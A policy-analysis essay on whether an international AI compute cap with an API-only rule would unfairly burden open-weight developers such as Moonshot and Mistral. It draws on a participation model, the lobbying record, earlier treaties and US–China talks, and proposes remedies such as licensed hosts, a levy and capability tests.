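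Two days later, on 24 July, dozens of companies signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open models increase competition, give customers more control and help defenders find weaknesses. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers can't control the weights after release or easily trace modified versions. But they opposed a ban and asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

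Anthropic did not sign the open letter even after Google and OpenAI had, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, later counted 235 signatories. Many had an obvious interest in the outcome, including Nvidia, which sells chips, and Microsoft and Google, which host open models.

The New York Times has the most detailed account of OpenAI and Anthropic's private lobbying against Chinese models, which The Decoder summarises in *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. More than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials told the newspaper that the two companies had based their case on national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the lobbying would secure the two companies' market position, and organised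 a response through private messages and calls. The White House had considered sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies working with Chinese developers, but backed off after the protests.

OpenAI told the New York Times that both open and closed models have a role, and Anthropic declined to comment. Amodei had already denied that Anthropic ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or terrorists. The Decoder also notes that the newspaper is suing two of the companies involved, OpenAI and Microsoft, over copyright.

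A commercial motive is a good reason to check a company's claims, especially those made in private, where nobody else can challenge them. It also helps explain which risks a company emphasises. But it doesn't make the claims false. Government testers confirmed that users can remove a published model's safeguards. The companies defending open weights admitted that they can't control what happens after release, and this admission is particularly credible because it hurts their case.

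The same applies to the other side's arguments. Nvidia would profit from wider use of open models, but Hugging Face did need one to investigate the attack. Amodei's objection to a ban goes against his company's immediate commercial interest, which makes it more credible. But he also supports stricter chip controls and action against distillation, which would both hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Whether those policies are wise depends on what they would achieve.

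Motive matters more when it is evident in a rule's design. If equally capable American models stayed available, a ban on only Chinese models would protect American companies without a difference in misuse risk to justify it. If a government instead restricted a Chinese and an American model because both had failed the same test, Anthropic might still gain customers, but critics would have to show that the test was wrong.

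## Would the unequal burden keep states out of a compute agreement?

A state may lose more than its rivals under an agreement and still be better off signing it. Its decision depends on how much it fears the risk, what would happen if it refused, and whether the companies that bear the loss can stop it from joining.

### The participation condition

A government that considers only its own country's interests joins if:

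R − C + T > O

- **R** is the value to the state of the risk that the agreement removes if it joins.
- **C** is everything that membership costs, including its developers' losses, inspections and the AI progress it gives up.
- **T** is what other members give it for joining, such as money or access to chips.
- **O** is what it expects to get by staying out, compared with a world without any agreement.

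States differ most in O, which is what a state gets by refusing to join. O is zero for a state whose refusal would make the agreement collapse. If the others would go ahead anyway, a state that stays out still gets most of the extra safety and bears none of the burden, though the members may punish it.

The table applies the condition to three imaginary states, using invented numbers in billions of dollars a year. Aldria is one of two leading AI powers, and no agreement can work without it. Belmark has one good open-weight developer, but the other states would go ahead without it. Corvina has no developer, and its firms download the models they use.

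| State | Risk removed if it joins (R) | Loss from the API-only rule | Other costs | Transfers (T) | Value of joining | Value of staying out (O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldria | 100 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Belmark | 60 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| Corvina | 20 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 21 | 20 |

Aldria and Belmark each lose $10 billion from the API-only rule. Aldria joins anyway because its only alternative is no agreement. It would refuse only if the rule cost it more than $60 billion. Belmark stays out, but it would sign without the API-only rule, since joining would then be worth $55 billion to it. The members could also get Belmark to join by making it $8 billion worse off outside the agreement, for example through sanctions.

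Joining would not make Corvina any safer, so even a cost of $3 billion would keep it out if the members offered nothing in return.

Whether Aldria would join depends on R, the value it places on the risk removed. If R were $45 billion, Aldria would refuse because of the API-only rule. If R were $20 billion, it would refuse even without the rule. The rule changes Aldria's decision only when R is between $40 billion and $50 billion, where Aldria would be close to undecided anyway.

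China and the United States are both in Aldria's position. The direct loss to Chinese firms would also be tiny relative to China's economy. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot had a combined revenue run rate of about $3.4 billion in August. If they lost 23 per cent of that, as the API seller without spare chips did in the earlier example, it would come to about $0.8 billion a year, or 0.004 per cent of an economy of roughly $20 trillion. China's influence abroad and the help that open models give its chipmakers could be worth far more, but nobody seems to have estimated their value.

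France is more like Belmark. It would care about Mistral's losses, and it could reasonably expect the United States and China to go ahead without it.

A state in Aldria's position can also offer to sign if the others drop the API-only rule. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has a cap but no such rule, so an agreement can include a cap without the rule. If the other members value the agreement much more than the rule, they'll probably agree to drop it. The unequal burden is therefore more likely to change what the agreement contains than to prevent it. Aldria has a reason to threaten refusal even if it would sign anyway, so its public objections are poor evidence of what it would do.

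### When a rival gains more

A government may also compare its gain with its rival's, because the rival could use a larger gain to build a stronger army or industry. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. A simple way to write it is:

U = G − k(H − G)

G is the state's own gain, H is its rival's gain, and k is how much the state minds the difference between them. The state joins if U is positive.

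Suppose Aldria gains $50 billion from the agreement, its rival gains $90 billion, and k is 1.5. Then U is 50 − 60 = −10, and Aldria refuses a deal that would make it better off. Without the API-only rule, which hardly mattered to Aldria in the first calculation, Aldria would gain $60 billion. If its rival's gain stayed the same, U would be 60 − 45 = 15, and Aldria would sign. Each $1 billion that Aldria loses lowers U by 2.5, because it reduces Aldria's own gain and also widens the gap with its rival.

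This seems a fair description of how the United States and China see AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A state that expects to overtake its rival has more to lose from a halt than one that expects to stay behind.

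The American and Chinese governments could each believe that the cap favours the other. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. Chinese officials could complain that the cap preserves that lead, because American laboratories would keep the largest existing models and nobody could train new ones of that size. Both complaints have some basis, since the cap would protect the lead at first but erode it if developers kept finding ways to train better models within the cap.

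An API-only rule would strengthen the Chinese complaint because it would burden Moonshot much more than Anthropic. Sealed escrow with an exemption for published models would burden Anthropic much more than Moonshot, which would strengthen the American complaint.

### Firms that can block a treaty

A government that wants to join may fail to get the agreement approved at home. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. Companies that expect to lose their business have a strong reason to lobby senators, while most voters, who would each gain a little safety, have less reason to. The president could avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, but a later president could abandon it more easily than a treaty.

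Protests by American technology companies in July helped to stop the White House from banning Chinese open models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on 4 August officials told the leading laboratories that open-weight models would be exempt from the government's voluntary testing programme. Some officials had considered restrictions, but people across the industry had objected, including Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

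Much of this resistance came from companies that sell chips or host other people's models. An API-only rule could therefore face as much organised opposition in the United States as in China, even though Chinese developers would lose more.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it is very unlikely to reject one that the party leadership wants. Chinese companies would therefore have to persuade officials before the government settled its position. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu had a chance to do that this summer, when the Ministry of Commerce consulted them about export limits.

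Barnett lists the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, but he classifies this one as reversible. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. A few years of successful lobbying could therefore do permanent damage if someone released such a model during that time.

### Four earlier treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits on battleships and similar large warships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan's negotiators had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure but settled for 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan also had reason to accept because it could not have won a shipbuilding race against American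 industry.

Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and they became more powerful in the 1930s. As Finke explains, a signatory could end the treaty with two years' notice, without giving a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and demanded equality, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. A state may accept unequal terms because it is weaker or gets something in return, but it may leave once its situation or government changes.

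The comparison with battleship limits fails because a state that left a compute agreement could publish a stored model's weights the same day, and nobody could recover them if the state later rejoined. Battleships took years to build and rival navies could count them, so two years' notice gave everyone time to react.

**The Non-Proliferation Treaty** of 1968 recognises five states with nuclear weapons and forbids other members from acquiring them. About 190 states have joined. Most of them had no realistic prospect of building a bomb or could rely on an ally that had one, and the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. India refused to sign and called the treaty discriminatory. It had the scientists to build a bomb, and it bordered China, a rival with nuclear weapons. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and more in 1998. The United States imposed sanctions after the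 1998 tests, but it lifted most of them within about three years and signed a civilian nuclear trade agreement with India in 2008.

Nearly all states can therefore accept permanent inequality if they lose little by it, but a capable state with a dangerous rival may refuse to join, and pressure on it may not last. The most obvious difference with a compute agreement is that most members of the nuclear treaty gave up weapons they didn't have, whereas laboratories in Japan and Singapore already use downloaded models. The equivalent of the treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology would be guaranteed API access, which is hard to rely on after the American order of June 2026.

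A few states refusing to join would also matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but they argue that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. A compute agreement that worked only as well as the treaty would therefore not be enough for them.

**The Montreal Protocol** of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals ten more years to comply. China and India still stayed out, because they expected to need many more refrigerators and didn't want to pay for more expensive substitutes. In 1990 the members created a fund to make joining cheaper, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricted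 trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out less attractive.

This is the most encouraging of the four cases, since two large states joined once the terms improved. But their objection was mainly about cost, and companies were already developing substitutes for the banned chemicals. A hosted model is a poor substitute for an open-weight one when a bank or army needs to work offline. The sums are also very different, with Zhipu alone spending over $300 million on research and development in the first half of 2026. Finke also points out that AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did. The ten-year delay that was reasonable for refrigerators would make little sense for models that others overtake within months.

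**The Kyoto Protocol** limited greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries but not for developing ones. In July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the text, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any such agreement that did not also bind developing countries over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

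Senators objected to an inequality written into the text of the Kyoto Protocol. An API-only rule would be easier to defend in a debate because it would impose equal duties, even though their effects would be unequal. Sealed escrow that exempted published models would look much more like Kyoto, because a Chinese company could keep selling its model while an American company had to stop. Kyoto took effect in 2005 without the United States, but a compute agreement would not be useful without it.

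China today is a mixture of these cases. It is strong enough to refuse, as India did, and an API-only rule would take away something it already has. But unlike India, which had little say over the nuclear treaty's terms, China would help write a compute agreement and could reject any clause it found intolerable.

### What compute proposals assume about joining

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to follow once the United States and China agree. They think most governments would want to join when they understood the risk, and they propose offering members benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might be dangerous if unsupervised. The coalition would use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against states that stayed outside, then sanctions and visa bans if necessary. If a state still seemed to be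 working towards superintelligence, members could act to disrupt the project.

These measures raise T and lower O in the participation condition. They would work well on Corvina, which makes no chips, and probably on Belmark, whose developer needs imported chips. They would do much less to bring in the United States, because the coalition would hardly exist without it. The incentives are therefore strongest for the states whose refusal matters least, and the two indispensable states would have to join mainly because they feared the risk.

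Access to chips could be an important incentive for China to join. If membership gave Chinese companies legal access to chips that American export controls now deny them, they might gain more from that than they lost from an API-only rule. But on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. KJZZ reports that Trump said a few days later that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none.

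American policy could also limit what the coalition can offer countries without developers. Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforced this, Corvina might only be able to use chips over the internet, which would leave it as dependent on the United States as it would be if it used models through an API.

An agreement could work without a particular state at first but need it later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would need to bring that country in or limit its supply of chips before then. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might manage a few holdouts, but not if they had already collected many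 untracked chips. States that expect a ban have a reason to stockpile chips before it starts.

Finke assumes a different membership in his July 2026 paper, with China and all the NATO states signed up. That includes France, so he doesn't ask whether Mistral's losses would keep France out. He also assumes that no member can switch off another's data centres. Members would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, and a member that felt badly treated could break the rules.

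Finke therefore emphasises letting members leave. A government's view of AI could change faster than its views on most other subjects, so it will want to know it can leave before it agrees to join. He recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

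A fixed term would reduce what an open-weight country risks by joining. If Belmark lost $10 billion a year, a five-year agreement would commit it to losing $50 billion, while a twenty-year agreement would commit it to losing $200 billion. Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades, which would cost Belmark much more than a five-year agreement.

Four months' notice is a weaker safeguard when a departing state could publish model weights. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips. But a departing state that already had an over-cap model wouldn't need to build anything. It could publish the weights on the day its membership ended, and the other members could not reverse the release, even with four months' warning.

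Finke also argues that governments care less about sovereignty when they fear a risk more. States accepted unprecedented international inspections of their nuclear facilities because they thought nuclear war was a terrible danger. The same reasoning would apply to the loss of an open-weight industry. A government that fears AI as much as nuclear war is unlikely to reject a treaty because of Moonshot's licensing income, but a government that fears AI less might reject it for that reason or many others.

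### The US–China talks

In 2023, the United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI near San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended the next round, in Switzerland in 2024, and said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit any capability as "a trap". The two sides did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

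The US and China revived their talks in 2026 because both governments were alarmed by how well Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that both sides confirmed in May they would begin an intergovernmental dialogue. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing advanced chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere. That might help the first meetings, but negotiators could hardly avoid chip exports in an agreement about compute.

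The dialogue has had a narrow agenda. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Experts interviewed by VOA expected the two sides to work on reporting serious incidents, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital, but not to hold broad talks on AI governance. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would also share testing methods.

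Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding on military AI after that meeting, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Trump promised "joint guardrails" the same week, although he had told an audience in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A compute agreement with foreign inspectors would be a much larger commitment than anything the two governments have announced.

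Open weights may have come up in these talks. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) cites American media reports that the May summit's agenda included the misuse of open-source tools by criminals and other non-state actors, but neither government confirmed this. Bessent said in May that the two countries wanted to make sure such groups didn't "get a hold of these models". Taken literally, that goal would rule out publishing the weights of a similarly capable model, though he may have been thinking of theft.

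The published accounts of the September and November meetings describe other subjects. On the day the September summit began, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that what the US government should do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention. The governments have released few details, so officials may have discussed the subject privately.

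The Wire China argues that open weights are an unusually promising subject for cooperation. Researchers in either country can download the same model and test it, so neither government has to trust the other's results. Both governments also want open models to flourish and have reason to fear a serious accident that would turn the public against these models. Shared safety tests could therefore be easier to agree on than a compute cap. But testing a model doesn't show who is running it, so an API-only rule would still need inspectors in data centres.

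Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and has left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. Without such an agenda, outsiders cannot know whether the Chinese government would refuse to give up the right to publish weights.

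### Is the open-weight burden the main obstacle?

There is fairly good evidence that the unequal burden is not the main obstacle to an agreement at present. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let people keep downloading existing models, so it avoids the burden of an API-only rule. They still judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. If governments reject a treaty that has no API-only rule, their reason must be something other than the burden of that rule.

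Low concern about the risk is probably the largest obstacle, because it makes R small. This obstacle may be shrinking. In November Trump joked that superintelligence "may be too super", a large change from the administration's indifference in 2025. But he has also called the technology almost completely good, and a president who believes that is unlikely to accept a halt of several years, whatever its effect on open-weight developers.

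Distrust over verification also reduces R. Suppose Aldria thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival will cheat, and that cheating would make the agreement worthless. It would then value the risk removed at $50 billion instead of $100 billion, and would gain nothing from joining after costs. In this example, distrust costs Aldria five times as much as the API-only rule. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips. Barnett adds that states might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, even those that contain nothing forbidden.

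An API-only rule could make this distrust worse, because inspectors would also have to check which models a site was running and for whom. A Chinese ministry that might tolerate an inspector counting chips could object strongly to one who examined its use of Qwen. These more intrusive inspections may be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than the revenue lost by companies that publish weights.

The American wish to keep a technological lead would be another obstacle, even if the drafters dropped the API-only rule. The Straits Times quotes Bessent as saying that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He treats Chinese models as a reason to race, so an agreement that restricted those models might persuade him that the lead was less necessary. An API-only rule could therefore make some American officials more willing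 to join and Chinese officials less willing.

The burden on open-weight developers could still become decisive later. If both governments came to fear the risk, trusted the inspections and agreed on chips, only smaller disputes would remain, and one of them could be over the right to publish existing models. The clearest evidence that the burden was decisive would be China accepting the cap and the inspections but refusing to sign until the others removed the API-only rule. An offer by China of a major concession to keep the right to publish, such as access to military data centres, would also be evidence.

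Protests from Moonshot or Alibaba would show much less, since the companies would lose money even if their government hardly cared. If Chinese officials started refusing licences for large open releases on their own initiative, that would suggest the government could tolerate the loss. Negotiation could settle the question, but neither government is yet known to have proposed a compute cap to the other.

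## Can the burden be evened out without giving up the restriction?

Negotiators could keep an API-only rule but change it so that publishers lose less. The table lists six possible changes. People have proposed some of them for AI, at least in part, and others come from treaties or regulation in other fields.

| Change | Whose loss it reduces | Who pays | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
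| Several licensed hosts | Developers that license or install their models, and their users | The hosts, for security and inspections | Several AI proposals contain the licences |
| Supervised copies abroad, with a guarantee against cut-off | Importing countries | Those countries, perhaps with help from development banks | Gomes proposes most of the mechanisms; the guarantee resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of nuclear technology |
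| A levy on closed models | Open-weight developers | Closed laboratories and their customers | The Montreal Protocol's fund |
| Access to serving capacity | Developers short of chips | States or companies with spare chips | Scher and colleagues offer AI infrastructure to all members |
| Tests instead of a compute line | Publishers of less dangerous models, and their users | Governments or developers, for the tests | Özcan and colleagues, and MacCarthy |
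| An equal burden on closed laboratories | Nobody under sealed escrow; customers under price regulation | Closed laboratories | Miotti's 2023 draft would ban all use; price regulation comes from public utilities |

### More hosts, in more countries

If any data centre in a member state could host K3 once it met a common security standard, Moonshot would lose its download page but could still collect fees from every host. In the earlier example of four companies, the rule eliminated half of the income from other hosts. If the rule eliminated none of it, a licensor without spare chips would lose 8 per cent of its income instead of 18. An installer like Mistral could reduce its loss even more by getting its customers licensed as hosts. If the customers who provide half of its installation income qualified, its loss without spare chips would fall from 73 per cent to 38.

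Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals. Two would license developers or users, and two would make companies that rent out chips check who their customers are. These measures are meant to enforce limits on AI, but inspectors could also use the resulting records to see who was running K3 and for whom.

Every extra host adds a place where someone could steal the weights. If each host had a 1 per cent chance of a leak each year, ten hosts would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one leak within five years. That is a serious risk for an unpublished model, but hosts of published models like K3 could skip the most expensive protection against spies.

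Gomes suggests preventing copying by running very capable models only on chips that can prove to an outside authority which program they are running (attestation). Researchers have built prototypes, but mostly for ordinary processors. In one test that Gomes cites, AI chips ran DeepSeek models about twelve times as fast as ordinary processors. Ordinary processors with attestation are therefore a poor way to serve a model as large as K3, and for now human inspectors would have to do much of the checking.

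Importing countries would still need protection against an order like the American one of June 2026. Four of the eight proposals include kill switches for AI hardware. Gomes wants no single government, company or regulator to control such a switch. An order to stop the chips would work only if several parties had signed it cryptographically. He would also let chips work offline under a licence that the authorities renew from time to time. If the licence expired, the chips would slow down or stop.

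Under the consensus rule in Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China could cut Japan off by refusing to renew its licence. A real guarantee would renew the licence automatically unless both governments agreed to end it. This would protect Japan from either government acting alone, but not from the two acting together. It would also slow the response to an emergency, such as a discovery that the model could help people make a biological weapon.

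Importing countries would also need chips. Gomes cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. Many other countries would therefore have to share a regional copy of the model. He suggests that bodies linked to the African Union, ASEAN in Southeast Asia or Mercosur in South America check the hardware, and that development banks help fund the first projects. Gomes wants the weights to stay open on supervised hardware, so he would probably find an API-only rule too strict. However, the same bodies could supervise a hosted copy.

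### A levy on closed models

Under a levy, closed laboratories would pay a percentage of their income from over-cap models into a fund for developers that may no longer publish:

levy rate = compensation ÷ income from over-cap closed models

At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's income would come from models over the cap. Their latest annual run rates total about $135 billion, compared with $3.4 billion for Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot together and $0.4 billion for Mistral. The table assumes that the three Chinese companies lose the same share of their income as the API seller in the earlier example, and that Mistral loses the same share as the installer.

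| Case | Compensation per year | Levy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ample spare chips: the Chinese firms lose 6%, Mistral 28% | $0.32 billion | 0.2% |
| No spare chips: the Chinese firms lose 23%, Mistral 73% | $1.07 billion | 0.8% |
| No spare chips, and closed laboratories' income halves | $1.07 billion | 1.6% |
| The fund replaces all four companies' income | $3.8 billion | 2.8% |
| No spare chips; open-weight income grows tenfold, closed income doubles | $10.7 billion | 4.0% |

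These rates would be lower if Google, xAI and ByteDance also paid, and they are only as accurate as the revenue figures behind them. Even so, closed laboratories could easily afford the levy in every case. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, gives Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 5.5 as $20 per million output tokens. If Anthropic passed on a 0.8 per cent levy in full, the price would rise to $20.16.

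The politics would be much harder. In the case without spare chips, American companies would provide most of the money, and nearly three quarters of it would go to Chinese companies. The Montreal Protocol's first fund cost its members about $53 million a year, while this fund would cost between 6 and 20 times as much in the first two cases. Gomes describes a more recent precedent, in which the US government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. This shows that a government can collect a share of AI sales, but the money went to the US government, and the arrangement's legality is disputed.

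Auditors could check the closed laboratories' income fairly easily, although they would need a rule for products that use several models. The publishers' losses are harder to audit, because nobody can observe what Moonshot would have earned without the restriction, and Moonshot would have a reason to exaggerate. The fund could instead pay each company a fixed share of its licensing and installation income from the year before the agreement, and reduce the payments to zero over perhaps five years. This would be simple to check but unfair to fast-growing companies.

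A levy leaves the restriction in place, so it gives up almost no safety directly. However, a company might publish a model just to qualify for payments, so the drafters should count only models published before negotiations began. The money would not reach a hospital that can no longer run its own copy of a model unless the drafters also gave users a claim on the fund.

### Chips for answering queries

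Access to serving capacity could remove much of the loss that the levy would otherwise have to cover. On the assumptions above, enough spare chips would reduce the four companies' losses from $1.07 billion to $0.32 billion a year. A thousand H100s, which cost about $26 million a year to rent at $3 per chip-hour, could run 15 copies of K3 at Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64 chips each.

Scher and colleagues would offer AI infrastructure to members, and the drafters could reserve part of it for companies that lose the right to publish. The United States' existing Validated End User programme, which dates from 2007, might suit this purpose. It lets approved companies receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment, provided that they accept monitoring and limits on use. In November, however, the United States tightened controls on both chip sales and rentals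 to Chinese firms.

Supplying chips for answering queries carries a safety risk because many of them can also train models. Renting out the chips in monitored data centres, where inspectors would already be checking for illegal training, would be safer than selling them. But Moonshot would then depend on a provider that could cut off its access. China might prefer to give up some income and wait for Huawei to make more chips.

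### Tests instead of a compute line

A capability test would let developers publish less dangerous models no matter how much compute went into them. Özcan and colleagues think open access may remain appropriate for most models, including many existing ones. For riskier models that are useful to science, they suggest two narrower kinds of access. Approved researchers could download the weights, much as they can now obtain sensitive genetic and health data from the American archive dbGaP or from UK Biobank. Other people could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them its weights. Özcan and colleagues admit that some future models may be too dangerous for any kind of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

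Model weights shared only with approved researchers may not stay restricted for long. Meta released its first LLaMA models this way in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Giving researchers access through a sandbox is safer, but someone has to pay for it and decide who may use it.

Tests can also miss a dangerous ability. Suppose five unpublished over-cap models were too dangerous to release, and the tests had a 90 per cent chance of catching each one. There would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one got through, and nobody could recall it once it was released. A stricter pass mark would lower that risk but keep more harmless models off the internet.

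Experts also disagree about what to test. Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports on biological misuse. The National Academies of Sciences mostly studied specialised design tools and found no immediate ability to produce a pandemic pathogen. The RAND Corporation studied general models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert-level knowledge. Both thought a user still needed considerable expertise. But a government that read only one report might choose a very different standard depending on which report it read.

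Developers can't yet solve the problem by building safeguards that survive modification. Researchers are trying to erase dangerous knowledge from models and make safeguards harder to remove. But Gomes cites a UK AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can undo current protections within minutes.

The United States and China could start developing such tests without a treaty. Loke and Casper propose in The Wire China that experts from both countries form a working group, with input from the leading developers, to exchange concerns and methods. The group might later agree on standards for high-risk open-weight models. It could also discuss red lines for closed models, which would address the complaint that only developers who release their weights face scrutiny. The US government's CAISI already tests Chinese open models, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has tested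 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that the US and China were among 21 Asia-Pacific economies that signed a statement in July backing open-source models with "strong security assurance". The two countries also planned to share testing methods at their November talks, but that is still far from agreeing on which models may be public.

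A test would be hard to verify before a model's weights are published, when verification matters most. Anyone can repeat a test on published weights, but testing an unpublished model requires its developer's consent. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but China's rules don't give independent evaluators continuing access to a laboratory. In the United States, such access is only a proposal by Amodei. Each government would have to trust the other's tests or negotiate access for its own testers.

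### Making closed laboratories lose as much

Requiring sealed escrow for every model above the cap, and banning the sale of access to published ones, would treat all developers alike. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, these rules would eliminate about $135 billion a year of Anthropic's and OpenAI's income to correct an inequality of about $1 billion. Publishers would also lose more than under an API-only rule, because they would have to close their own APIs. The rules only make sense for models too dangerous for anyone to run. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden copies.

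Price regulation would leave the models running but make closed laboratories share more of the benefit. Global Times lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at $3.96 per million output tokens. If regulators made Anthropic charge the same for Opus 5.5, Anthropic would earn 80 per cent less per token. Customers in importing countries would gain a lot, but DeepSeek would have to compete with a stronger model at its own price, which could increase open-weight publishers' losses.

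A milder rule would require closed laboratories to serve customers in all member states and charge them no more than customers at home. It would help importing countries without undercutting DeepSeek as much. Regulators could easily compare price lists, but they would also have to test the service, since a laboratory could charge foreign customers the same price for slower answers or a weaker model. The rule would give more people access to the best closed models, so the laboratories would still need to screen for misuse.

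### Which changes work together?

The best combination probably starts with tests, because they would free models like Apertus from a restriction that does little for safety. Licensed hosts would run the models that failed, and some of these hosts would be in importing countries, with a guarantee against cut-off. Developers short of chips would get serving capacity, and a small levy would pay for tests and cover some of the remaining losses. Sealed escrow would apply only to models too dangerous to run, whether or not their developers had published them.

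The drafters could also let the threshold for publication change over time. Finke describes an agreement in which states raise the limit on training compute once they have met agreed conditions. States could similarly allow publication of a failed model once defences had improved or equally capable models were public. Otherwise, a rule meant for the most dangerous models of 2027 might still restrict them after they had become ordinary.

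**A Chinese open-weight firm** such as Moonshot would lose little money. If K3 passed the tests, Moonshot could go on publishing it. If K3 failed, the earlier formula gives Moonshot an income gain of about 2 per cent, provided that all its hosts won approval and it had ample chips. This also assumes that only 10 per cent of its API income depends on the fame of its free models. If the share were 30 per cent, Moonshot would lose 14 per cent of its income.

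Moonshot would also become dependent on the authorities that approve hosts and on whoever supplied the extra chips. China's draft export controls could stop Moonshot from supplying a new model to a foreign host, even if the treaty allowed the transfer. Approval under a treaty would not oblige anyone to buy Moonshot's products, either. Global Times reports that in October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Moonshot could face the same treatment, however well its hosts were supervised.

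**A non-profit publisher** would gain the most from replacing the compute threshold with tests. The makers of Apertus could very likely keep its weights public, and the levy could pay for the testing, since 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's income would raise $13.5 million a year. But if a university group's more capable over-cap model failed the tests, compensation based on lost sales would pay the group nothing. The fund could instead give it a grant to run a sandbox where researchers could study the model. A student with an unusual idea would still need approval to try it on the weights, so some useful experiments would never happen.

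**A government that fine-tunes foreign weights** might notice little change at first. DeepSeek-V3, which Rakuten AI 3.0 is built on, is old enough that it might well pass. Japanese developers could then keep modifying it, within any limit on post-training. If a stronger model failed, Japan could have a copy in a Japanese data centre, with a guarantee that access wouldn't be cut off, but its developers would need the host's permission to change the weights.

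The host would have to inspect the training data or test each new version, even when the change was small. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment that Gomes cites, ten well-chosen training examples were enough to weaken the safeguards. If Japanese developers made 50 versions a year and each test took a week, one team of testers would be busy for almost the whole year.

Barnett describes another way to control a dangerous model, which is to monitor its use for prohibited work such as weapons development. Japan would then not need approval for every version, but inspectors would see more of how its ministries used the model. Neither method suits a defence ministry that wants to train a model on classified data, because it would have to let outsiders examine the data, the finished version or its daily use. It might reasonably prefer a weaker public model that it could change without permission.
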